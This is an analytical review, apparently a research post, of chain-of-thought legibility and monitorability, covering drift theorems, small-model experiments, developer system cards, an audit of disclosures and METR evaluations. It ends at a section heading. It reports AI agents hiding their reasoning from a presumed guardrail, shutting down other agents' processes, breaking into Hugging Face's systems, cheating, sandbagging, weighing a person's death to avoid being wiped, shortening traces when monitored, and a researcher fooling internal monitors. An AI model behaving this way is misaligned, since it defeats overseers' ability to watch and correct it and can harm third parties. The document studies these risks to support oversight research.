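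Reading individual traces closely can settle questions that a grader's score can't. *The Unintelligibility is Ours* tested DeepSeek V3.2, a later open model, on puzzles about the order of events named after animals. The traces began in nearly complete sentences. Later they dropped verbs and spaces, shortened "Dog" to "Dg", and occasionally used a Chinese phrase for "at least". DeepSeek had penalised long traces in training, so this looked like a private code for saving tokens.

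But the shorthand doesn't save tokens. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and a 92-token passage of shorthand would have taken only 89 tokens with the words written out. A Chinese phrase in another trace contained a typing error of the kind people make when they enter Chinese by its sound on an English keyboard. The author concluded that the models were imitating people's hurried notes. That seems right for these examples, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning made the shorthand more common, because a trace can get terser towards its end without the model having become terser during training. Comparing checkpoints from different stages of training would answer that.

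### A mathematical definition of drift

Finished models come with histories that outsiders know only in part. Sullivan and Koller reduced this problem by proving what training permits in principle and then giving small, publicly available base models further training on a known task. They define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here P(· | x) is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write in response to a prompt x, and π(· | x) is the model's distribution. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely a person is to write a text than the model is, averaged over the texts people would write. E_x averages this over prompts. Drift is zero only if the model writes each text exactly as often as people do. Nobody knows P,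 so Sullivan and Koller treat it as a fixed unknown.

Suppose there were only two ways to finish the problem about John's dog. People write "the grooming costs $70" 90% of the time and "the dog costs $70" 10% of the time, and a model's percentages are reversed.

0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 1.76

If the model used the normal phrase only once in a thousand answers, drift would be about 5.89, and it would approach infinity as that frequency fell to zero. The measure therefore depends on what the model has stopped writing, regardless of how odd the replacement is. A model that always solved the problem with the same flawless textbook sentence would have infinite drift by this measure, though most people would not call that drift.

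### The three theorems

According to Theorem 1, outcome-based reinforcement learning puts no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that responds to every prompt with the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the answer most likely to be correct. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but it increases drift without limit.

In the proof, a training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, including many sequences that no real training algorithm would follow. The theorem therefore shows that the reward wouldn't prevent extreme drift, but leaves open whether anything would cause it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite work suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would keep drift small.

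Theorem 2 is that supervised fine-tuning does have an upper limit. This kind of training pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples, and the examples are a fixed distance from human language, so the model can't go on drifting forever. But the limit depends on the starting model and the examples, and could be very high. If a developer fine-tuned a model on traces that already contained odd language, the theorem would still hold, and the model would learn the odd language. (o3's repetitive loops seem to have come from a stage that included supervised fine-tuning.)

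Theorem 3 has the most worrying interpretation. For any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers will have to accept increasing drift to keep improving their models in this way.

The proof depends on the definition of drift. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift by definition, whatever its traces look like. A model whose drift is within some limit can always gain reward by becoming slightly more like the highest-reward model, and that takes it past the limit.

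The reward lost to a limit can be tiny. In another invented example, people get a question right 90% of the time. A model gets it right more often, but writes exactly what people write on the way to each answer.

| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 |
| 100% | infinite |

With a limit of 0.60, this model would give one more wrong answer in 10,000. The limit would also rule out the model that swapped the dog for the grooming, which had a drift of 1.76. In this example, the developer could forbid the harmful drift with almost no loss of accuracy, and the theorem would still be true.

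Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts. They reason that on a task people mostly get wrong, most human traces lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept writing those traces but gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a new sense. This is correct, but the model could instead write the correct solutions that a few skilled people would write, and write them more often than people do. Its distribution would then move away from the human average while its traces remained perfectly readable.

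The theorem also doesn't show how steeply the achievable reward rises as the limit on drift loosens. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and have not yet tested the theorem experimentally. Performance fell slightly when DeepSeek added a language reward, which is consistent with the theorem but equally consistent with an ordinary trade-off between two rewards.

### Thirty small training runs

The reward allows drift but does not require it. Sullivan and Koller suggest that drift happens as a side effect of learning something new. A model that has to discover new behaviour during training may also discover new ways of writing. Its language can stay the same if the base model can already do the task, because training then only has to bring that ability out.

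The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model was trained five times with outcome-based reinforcement learning and five times with supervised fine-tuning, with only the random seed changing between repeats. The small models stand in for frontier models because arithmetic that is trivial for a large model is new and difficult for them.

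Because P is unknown, the researchers measured legibility instead of drift. They had three other small models guess each trace's answer from only fragments of the trace, cut off at different points. In a second version, the guesses came from "siblings", the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The last two columns of the table compare the legibility of the two kinds of trace across all cut-off points. A negative number means that the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow.

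| Base model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma fit the theory. They could hardly do the task before training, and reinforcement learning made their traces less legible than fine-tuning did. Qwen already reached the right answer about 61% of the time, but it often continued past the answer and wrote a new question, which lowered its score. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop, and its legibility for outside readers was almost the same under both methods. Every gap kept its sign when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. They also confirmed that the models were using their traces, since giving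 a model the trace from a different problem made its original answer much less likely.

Three models are weak evidence for a theory about when drift happens. Qwen differed from the others in size, training data, accuracy and familiarity with the task, and any of these might explain its result. The measure also depends partly on the order of a trace, because a reader who sees half of it will guess better if the important calculation comes early. Some reinforcement learning traces began with several lines restating the facts, which could lower their scores without making them harder to read. But others do show a real change in the language. One Llama run produced "The shoes cost for each pair of shoes is 60", which is worse English than the fine-tuned version of the same solution.

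Sullivan and Koller conclude from the sibling test that each run of Llama and Gemma developed its own way of writing. If so, even a model with the same origin and the same training data might not be a reliable monitor. But the comparison is slightly biased against reinforcement learning, because the fine-tuned siblings had all learned from the same example solutions and would be expected to follow one another. For both Llama and Gemma, the gap was also smaller with sibling readers than with outside readers, which suggests that the runs had not drifted in entirely separate directions.

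In the small-model experiments in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, models that began to write nonsense used some of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", in independent runs with different seeds. The starting model may make some odd words more likely than others. Runs from the same starting model therefore seem to share some odd language and each develop some of their own, but nobody has measured how much of each.

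### From open models to closed ones

Sullivan and Koller's runs partly diverged even though they had the same starting model, data and settings. A closed model differs from an open one in all of these, usually in ways that outsiders don't know, which makes it hard to infer the closed model's language from the open one's. Nobody could have predicted o3's use of "marinade" by reading traces from R1, and the word didn't turn up even in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from o3's developer.

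Open models can also lead researchers to expect closed models' traces to be clearer than they are. Readers who know the traces of many open models well find them mostly clear, so a researcher who had seen only those would have expected o3's traces to be clear too. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* reports that, in about 85,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, those from the best performers were the least helpful to weaker models. If that trend continues, the strongest closed models may be harder to follow than any open model, although a weaker model may also struggle because the reasoning is more advanced.

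Researchers can use open-weight models to study what causes language drift. Developers follow the same basic recipe of pretraining on human text and then rewarding correct answers. If part of that recipe causes drift, it should have some effect in open models too, even if the resulting words differ. To identify which part is responsible, researchers need to change one training setting while keeping the rest fixed, which they can do with an open model because they control its training. Researchers with access to o3's checkpoints could see that its vocabulary had changed, but not which part of the training was responsible.

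In the small-model experiments from autumn 2025, models doing school arithmetic wrote more and more nonsense when the researchers made the choice of tokens very random and also rewarded variety. With slightly less randomness, or without the extra reward, they wrote little or no nonsense. When the researchers rewarded a model for departing from its original behaviour, it solved the problem in plain English and then added hundreds of meaningless tokens at the end. Tight length limits didn't produce the compressed private language the researchers had hoped for. With a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped reasoning and guessed.

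These results are fragile. In a longer run on harder mathematics, nonsense appeared without any reward for variety. A commenter who trained a different small model to forecast events reported that a length target did produce strange language, and that the effect depended on the exact target (the commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote). If the same setting affects two small models differently, its effect in a closed model hundreds of times larger is unknown. Most of the nonsense traces also still contained the useful reasoning in plain language, so they may be a poor model of drift that affects the reasoning itself.

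Sullivan and Koller go further than this evidence allows when they suggest that reinforcement learning on novel tasks caused the drift in frontier models. They reprint a passage from GPT-5's reasoning that is far stranger than anything their own models wrote. They also mention "Claudish", users' name for the clipped style of Anthropic's models, in which "only owners can merge" becomes "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." Their explanation could be right in both cases, but they had no access to either developer's training process, and a style that appears in answers could equally come from training on answers.

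A cause found in an open model applies to a closed one only if the closed model's training included it. R1's readable traces, for example, don't show that outcome-based training leaves language mostly alone, because DeepSeek also trained R1 for readability and, in the final stage, used a safety reward that graded the reasoning as well as the answer. Readers can correct for this because DeepSeek's paper describes the training. With a closed model, they would first need the developer to disclose how random the sampling was, whether the training tasks were beyond the base model's abilities, and whether any reward or example solution covered the trace. The developer could disclose all of this without releasing any traces.

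## What developers report about the legibility of their own models

A developer can read its own raw traces and publish what it finds, which exposes less than letting outsiders read them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published some findings of this kind in 2026. Their reports could replace outside access only if they measured the language of the traces in a way that readers could compare and check, and so far they mostly don't.

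Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives the most detailed account of language. Anthropic published it in June. In September, Anthropic published one *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 and another for Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Google DeepMind published a safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. The table's entries on Argon and Opus 5.5, and some of its entries on legibility, come from Davies and Bearman's November audit of these documents.

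| Model | Language of the raw traces | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Denser than in earlier models; "illegible thinking" clearly higher than in three of them, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | A legibility score, according to Davies and Bearman | "Weak evidence" that the model may be harder to monitor |
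| GPT-6 Astra | Some evidence on legibility, according to Davies and Bearman | "Substantial decrease" compared with previous models |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Cited by Davies and Bearman where they compare definitions of legibility | Monitor tested with and without the reasoning |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Still "legible"; scored in line with the measure that Davies and Bearman propose | "More challenging" than past models |

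The table contains almost no numbers. Anthropic shows Mythos 5's illegibility scores as bars in a chart and does not state them in the text. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's verdict on Argon but not its score.

### Claude Mythos 5's denser reasoning

Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, mostly because of jargon and telegraphic writing. In rare passages, the text is almost completely illegible. The evidence comes from an automated audit of the finished model and a review of its behaviour during training.

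In the audit, investigator models ran about 2,900 sessions with each Claude model, based on about 1,450 scenarios. Many scenarios tempted the model to misbehave, and others were routine. A judge model scored the sessions on several dozen qualities, including "illegible thinking", which Anthropic defines as "un-human-like thinking text that is difficult to follow". Mythos 5 scored clearly higher on this quality than Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6.

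This is close to the comparison that outsiders would like to make, since the same judge scored all four models on the same scenarios, although the prompts varied because the investigator reacts to what each model writes. Mythos 5's score for unfaithful thinking was about the same as Mythos Preview's and Opus 4.8's. So by Anthropic's measures, the traces became harder to read but not more misleading.

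Each model's score is an average over thousands of sessions, so a few very bad ones would barely change it. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models.

For the training review, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from much of the training process. Two older Claude models summarized them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour, and researchers then read some of the summaries and transcripts. The most notable finding was illegible reasoning during long attempts in a few training environments. Because summaries tend to replace odd wording with normal wording, this method would detect gibberish more easily than a word whose meaning had changed. Milder drift may therefore have been more common than the review suggests.

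A card puzzle produced the worst text. Near the end of training, Mythos 5 would start the puzzle in understandable language, but in most episodes with long reasoning the text gradually became incomprehensible. In the extreme excerpt that Anthropic printed, hyphens replace the spaces between words, arrows and skull emojis often take the place of ordinary grammar, and the model swears in German. Parts of the text can still be interpreted. The game looks like FreeCell, in which a player can park a few cards in empty cells, so "9♥-celled" presumably means that the nine of hearts is in one. The skulls seem to mark dead ends.

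The model typically switched back to a more normal style shortly before it used a tool or answered a person, so customers who looked for odd language in its answers would have found little.

The excerpt is good evidence that the language can break down within a single trace, but weaker evidence that the language changed during training, because Anthropic did not print an attempt at the same puzzle from early in training.

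In one incident, Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics problems accidentally ended up in the same workspace and began to shut down one another's processes. Some wrongly assumed that a guardrail was scanning their thinking for keywords, and chose to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". A researcher who only counted words might record this as drift, though it was a reaction to the situation and probably not a language habit learned in training. Anthropic observed this kind of conflict only once.

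As an extra check on the card, Anthropic had Mythos Preview compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. In its review, Mythos Preview described the draft as fair and listed reasoning legibility among the regressions the draft covered. It added that Anthropic had expected some regressions as likely side effects of decisions to improve the model in other ways, and that the draft did not explain those decisions. It did not specify whether legibility was one of the expected regressions. If it was, Anthropic knew of a trade-off relevant to research on drift. A review by one of the developer's own models is weak assurance, but this one identified an omission that readers of the card would otherwise have missed.

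### The 0 to 4 scale and its graders

Davies and Bearman recommend an average score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), like the one Emmons and colleagues used. A language model again grades the reasoning, and only solved tasks count. Davies and Bearman want developers to calibrate the grader against human ratings and report the score for several types of task. The standard is whether a person with the same language abilities as the user can follow the reasoning without outside help. An unexpected switch of language would therefore lower this score too, as would abbreviations that a reader would need a glossary to understand.

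Emmons and colleagues reported average legibility above 99% of full marks on their own scale for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1, and no trace from any model scored below 2. Since 2 is half of full marks, this minimum rules out traces of pure gibberish, which an average of 99% alone would allow in one of every hundred traces. At most 2% of the traces could have scored as low as 2.

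To calibrate a grader model, a developer would have people and the model rate the same sample of traces on the scale. The developer would adjust the model's instructions until the two sets of ratings agreed, then check the agreement on traces it had not used for the adjustment.

The sample should include plenty of illegible traces. Suppose people score 95 out of 100 traces as 4 and the other five as 1, for an average of 3.85. A grader that gives every trace a 4 averages 4.0 and agrees with the people 95% of the time, but it misses every illegible trace.

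A grader may also be too familiar with the language it is grading. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview judged Mythos 5 in the audits, and Mythos 5 then judged Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's own thinking had just scored badly for legibility, so if Mythos 5.1 used the same jargon, Mythos 5 might have treated it as normal. With each generation judging the next, a model family's language could drift a long way in small steps without any judge marking it down. There is no evidence that this has happened, and Mythos Preview did notice the change in Mythos 5.

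Emmons and colleagues also graded the traces with Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not favoured its own. The two graders gave similar results, which is some reassurance, but this check would not reveal a bias that both Gemini models share.

A developer could reduce this problem by keeping the same grader unchanged for years, or by regularly asking people outside the company to rate a sample of traces. The developer's own researchers may be less suitable, since people who read a model's traces every day probably learn its jargon too.

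### Harder to monitor is not the same as harder to read

OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra's monitorability drew significant scrutiny, and readers could easily mistake it for a report of language drift. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. At most output lengths, Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with a "full-context" monitor, which sees the trace as well as the actions.

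Monitorability depends on what a trace reveals, and even a perfectly clear trace can omit misbehavior. An agent that copies a password it should not have might write only "Now I'll check the configuration files." That sentence would get a 4 for legibility but give a monitor no evidence of the copying. A partly illegible trace can also be informative, as with the o3 trace that contained repeated nonsense followed by a plain admission that the model had held back its ability.

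Mythos 5 shows the same separation across many tests. Its traces were harder to read than Mythos Preview's. But Anthropic reports that in evaluations such as SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a secret task without being noticed, Mythos 5 was generally worse than Mythos Preview at hiding its intentions from a monitor that read its reasoning.

OpenAI's other findings suggest causes for Astra's decline that don't involve odd language. Davies and Bearman recount that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a trace "is greatly expanded", and that it can control what it writes in its trace substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol can. Gizmodo quotes the card's finding that merely telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its trace disproportionately. Press reports also said that Astra has a "looped transformer" design, which lets a model do more of its reasoning without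 writing it down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses this design.

In its safety overview, OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence in Astra's traces of steganography, which is reasoning hidden inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. OpenAI took this as a sign that Astra could evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. The argument seems to be that harder reasoning still has to appear in the trace, where Astra can't disguise it.

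This argument also depends on the trace being readable. If Astra wrote its reasoning in words nobody understood, a monitor could miss it just as it would miss a hidden message. Evidence on legibility therefore matters to OpenAI's conclusion, even though the decline in monitorability isn't evidence of drift. OpenAI adds that its worrying results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that overall Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

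In an October report on agents that had interfered with its misalignment monitoring, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' traces. Presumably, as Davies and Bearman suggest, it did so because readers would have found the originals hard to follow.

Google DeepMind called Argon harder to monitor than past models, but described its traces as legible, informative and "free of spontaneous obfuscation". It also found Argon no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling what its traces contain, after adjusting for their length. Anthropic based its "weak evidence" about Mythos 5.1 on the model's skill at controlling its thinking and at completing covert tasks without detection. Neither skill requires strange language, and a model with good control over its thinking could in principle keep its language unusually clear.

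### Davies and Bearman's audit

Davies and Bearman worked from public documents, with no access to traces. They started with 21 things that a developer could disclose about monitorability and scored each from 1 to 5 on five questions:

- How informative is it?
- Does a tested method for measuring it exist?
- Could outsiders verify it?
- How easily could a developer collect it?
- How likely are developers to agree to publish it?

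One author assigned the scores, another reviewed them, and about ten researchers commented on the highest-scoring candidates. Scores in the middle of the range had no formal definition, so the exact rankings depend partly on judgement.

They then chose indicators for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The first is that a trace exists and is necessary for complex reasoning. The others are that people can read the trace, that it reflects the actual reasoning, that monitors catch harmful behaviour, and that reading the trace tells them more than watching the model's actions does. If several indicators get worse at once, the earliest condition to fail shows where monitoring first broke down. Astra's growing ability to work without a trace already weakens the first condition, which comes before readability.

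Legibility got 18 points out of 25. The first version of the audit, from July, measured the share of reasoning tokens that count as human language. The November version replaced this with the 0 to 4 score, which is better for studying drift. For example, o3's loops might have scored well on the old measure because "marinade" is a human word.

For the audit, Davies and Bearman read the developers' most recent system cards, up to mid-October 2026, and research the developers had published in the previous year that mentions chains of thought. They marked each developer's disclosure on each indicator as full, partial or absent.

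| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party access and architecture details | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Legibility | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection of harmful behaviour | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Improvement in monitoring from reading the trace | Full | Full | Full |

A partial mark typically means that the developer covered only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data. The marks are coarse. Google DeepMind got only a partial mark for legibility, although Davies and Bearman say that the company reports legibility in line with their proposed measure. Anthropic got the same mark with a quite different measure. The marks also cover only what developers disclosed, so a full mark doesn't show that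 a result is accurate.

Davies and Bearman conclude that the developers' definitions, tests and metrics differ too much for direct comparison. Anthropic's June legibility score, for example, runs from 1 to 10, with higher scores being worse, and many of the scored sessions are attempts to provoke misbehaviour. The recommended scale runs in the opposite direction and counts only solved tasks, so no formula converts one score into the other. Mythos 5 might get nearly full marks on the recommended scale if the test left out the long attempts and unusual tasks that produced its worst text.

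For most indicators, Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing a test, partly because developers might train their models to do well on it. With legibility, that would mean training the traces to look legible. But drift could be studied without a common test if each developer kept its own test and grader fixed from one model to the next and published the figures. Anthropic changed its judge between June and September and enlarged the audit from about 1,450 scenarios to about 2,100, so the scores in its two cards aren't directly comparable.

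The five indicators also don't cover whether the developer trained the traces to be readable, which is the information that would help most in interpreting a legibility score. Davies and Bearman considered an indicator for how strongly training acts on the trace. They gave it 5 for informativeness but 1 for verifiability, and 12 points overall, because outsiders couldn't check it and developers treat it as a commercial secret. Argon's good result could therefore mean either that its language did not drift or that Google DeepMind trained the drift away.

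### What outsiders can check without the traces

Nobody outside the companies can reproduce the legibility results for Mythos 5, Astra or Argon without raw traces. Anyone can run gpt-oss-120b and R1, so outsiders can check the scores that Emmons and colleagues gave those models, but they can't check the scores for the two Gemini models. Readers can see that Anthropic's card-puzzle excerpt is hard to follow, but not confirm that most long attempts at the puzzle ended that way.

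Some related claims need no access to the text:

- **Shorter traces under observation.** A customer could send Astra the same tasks with and without a sentence about a monitor and compare the billed reasoning tokens. This would test the claim that Astra shortens its trace, but not whether the shorter trace was harder to read.
- **Reasoning without a trace.** If a developer lets customers switch reasoning off, they can measure how many problems the model still solves and compare it with an earlier model.
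- **Dense writing in answers.** Early users of Mythos 5 told Anthropic that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places. Anyone can collect its answers and compare them with an older Claude model's, though style in answers is an uncertain guide to style in traces.
- **Monitoring by actions alone.** Outsiders can test how well a monitor does when it sees only what an agent does. They can't measure how much the raw trace would add.

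Petri is an open-source package from Anthropic that the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains. It runs a smaller version of the behavioural audit on models from many developers. A researcher could have its judge score the legibility of raw traces from an open-weight model, but only of summaries from a closed one.

Anyone can also repeat Davies and Bearman's marking, but they should save copies of the documents, because developers sometimes revise them. Anthropic corrected its June card twice within three weeks, and OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after publishing it, partly to say more about the limitations of its alignment tests.

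The most unflattering reports are probably accurate in what they disclose. A company that wanted to make its traces look better than they are would be unlikely to publish the card puzzle or announce a substantial decrease in monitorability. Favorable reports deserve more caution because the developer chooses the tasks, the grader and which figures to publish. Checking them requires someone who can read the traces, as METR has done for some developers' claims. Davies and Bearman want embedded evaluators or an independent verification body to repeat their audit with access to the traces.

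## METR's temporary access to raw traces

METR, the non-profit evaluator whose GPT-5 excerpts appeared earlier, has read raw traces from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Where it has given dates, the work took between six days and four weeks. METR assesses whether AI models could cause a catastrophe, so its remarks about the traces' language are mostly a by-product. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to their models and free credit for running them.

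METR wants raw traces because they help it catch models misbehaving. In experiments described in METR's *Progress Report* (2025), some models could use a clue only by reasoning about it in writing. Their traces almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to tell that they had used it.

### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, it had a language model search the reasoning for signs of cheating and deliberate underperformance. The search found many cases of cheating, and it helped persuade METR that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions meant to reveal anything about the model that could make METR's results misleading.

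METR published an illegible excerpt from GPT-5's reasoning and later called this kind of text "non-standard language". METR's excerpts share some of o3's odd vocabulary.

Sato, who works at METR, wrote on LessWrong that the material METR removed from the public report included details of the checklist, some context about an interim report sent to OpenAI on 1 August, and some longer extracts from the traces. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions, which is easy to believe of conclusions about risk. But the longer extracts would have been the most useful part for studying language, because they could show whether the strange passage was a brief lapse in a readable trace or typical of it.

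METR described its access in more detail for its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which took two weeks in November 2025. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November, a version with visible traces the next day, and a second checkpoint on 7 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

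METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Thirty came from ten runs each of three scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail, leak information or let someone die. Another 20 came from a test called Subversion Strategy Evals, and 31 came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR found several instances of non-standard language and printed two excerpts.

In one excerpt, the model considers reusing known solutions to programming problems, but writes that some "may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages of code in the programming language Rust. "Code illusions" is not a normal programming term, though the context suggests it means code that only looks correct. In the other excerpt, an executive named Kyle plans to delete the model and is trapped in a life-threatening situation. The model writes "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops",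 which drops a verb and an article but is easy to follow. The first excerpt would probably get a 3 on the 0 to 4 legibility scale because of its one odd phrase.

METR compared these traces with GPT-5's, but the result is ambiguous. METR mentions "some limited evidence" that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used non-standard language less often. In an appendix, it says the traces were similar in character overall and warns that the sample is too small for confident conclusions. METR did not have access to GPT-5's reasoning when it ran that model on the same three temptation scenarios, so more than a third of the transcripts had no GPT-5 reasoning to compare with.

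Even a well-matched sample of 81 would be small. If 1% of a model's traces were illegible, the chance that 81 randomly chosen traces would include none of them is

0.99⁸¹ ≈ 0.44

METR hoped to analyse the traces from all its main tests in future. OpenAI did not offer "zero data retention" on the version with visible reasoning, which may have been an obstacle because OpenAI could keep a record of what METR sent. An evaluator that reuses its tasks has good reason to avoid leaving such a record, because the developer could train later models on the tasks, even by accident. A study of drift that relied on fixed prompts would have the same problem.

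### A pilot with four companies

In November 2025, METR (2025) described a plan to assess entire companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time. It reported on its first attempt in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. For this assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces. The companies also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

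METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find it and shut it down.

This was potentially the best access any outsider is known to have had for studying drift. The same evaluators could read raw traces from four developers' models at about the same time, so they could have given the models the same hard problems and compared the language. That would have helped to settle whether o3's vocabulary was unique to OpenAI.

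The terms were also better than in METR's earlier work with OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could still influence what readers learned. Until it approved the use of its information, it could withdraw from the pilot without public notice. It could also have METR remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between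 the companies on capabilities or safety.

These choices make sense for an evaluator that needs companies to cooperate again, but they seriously limit the study of drift. Suppose METR had noticed that one company's traces were much stranger than the others'. That would have been a non-public fact and an unflattering comparison, only indirectly relevant to rogue deployments. The company could have asked METR to remove it, and METR might not have told readers that anything was missing. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't assume that the four companies' traces were similar just because METR didn't report a difference.

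#### What METR reported about the reasoning

The main finding on language in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. The report infers that monitoring their reasoning was likely to work. Part of the evidence was confidential information about architecture, which showed that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning steps without a reasoning trace. METR also measured how well models did on four benchmarks without reasoning.

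"Natural language" is a broad category that could cover DeepSeek's mixture of English and Chinese or much of what o3 wrote. In the report's executive summary and the progress report, METR gives no legibility scores and does not compare the developers' language. The finding also applies only to models from early 2026, not to GPT-6 Astra, which needs a trace for fewer tasks.

A METR researcher also played a misbehaving model to test the monitors that Anthropic uses on its internal agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But according to METR, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This is a good argument for monitoring traces if a model's traces are about as readable as a person's notes.

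METR also lists statements that the companies "did not intentionally train AI reasoning to look legible". Outsiders rarely get this information, and it is relevant to the dispute over whether o3 was typical. One researcher who studied o3 suggested that other developers' traces look normal because those developers trained them to. If the companies' statements are accurate, readable traces from the models in the pilot would be evidence against that suggestion.

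The statements leave some room for doubt. The word "intentionally" doesn't cover accidents such as OpenAI's mistaken grading of traces. A developer might also fine-tune a model on readable example traces, chosen for their good reasoning, without thinking of this as training for legibility. Companies can also be wrong about their own training. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make traces harder to monitor.

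### GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face transcripts

OpenAI gave METR (2026) raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol that June, along with updated answers to some of the pilot's questions. METR again worked under a non-disclosure agreement and again needed OpenAI's approval to publish, which it had not needed for the pilot. They had an informal understanding that the review was only meant to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions because of it. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. A finding about the language of hidden traces would also depend on such information.

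METR focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do and did not comment on the wording of its traces. It had commented on the wording of two earlier OpenAI models' traces, so perhaps nothing as striking as "marinade" stood out this time. That is weak evidence, though, because the evaluation was not meant to study wording. METR observed that the model reasoned substantially about the test environment, so its evaluators could presumably understand at least some of the traces.

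METR had far more text to work with after July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits, instead of the two days they had planned. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, with the raw traces included.

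#### Thirty verbatim excerpts

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the traces. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. It put the paraphrases in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose original meaning it was unsure of. For the beginning of one excerpt, it wrote only "unknown".

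This labelling is much clearer than in the papers that presented summaries of Claude's reasoning as raw traces, but the excerpts are still of little use for studying language. One verbatim excerpt, "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts", is missing an article and a verb. A paraphrase of another excerpt is an ordinary English sentence, "I need to urgently join the current team". Counting dropped words across all the excerpts would therefore measure METR's English as well as the model's. Even the verbatim excerpts often have gaps where METR cut text, and METR chose them for what they revealed about the incident.

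#### Hard to read for other reasons

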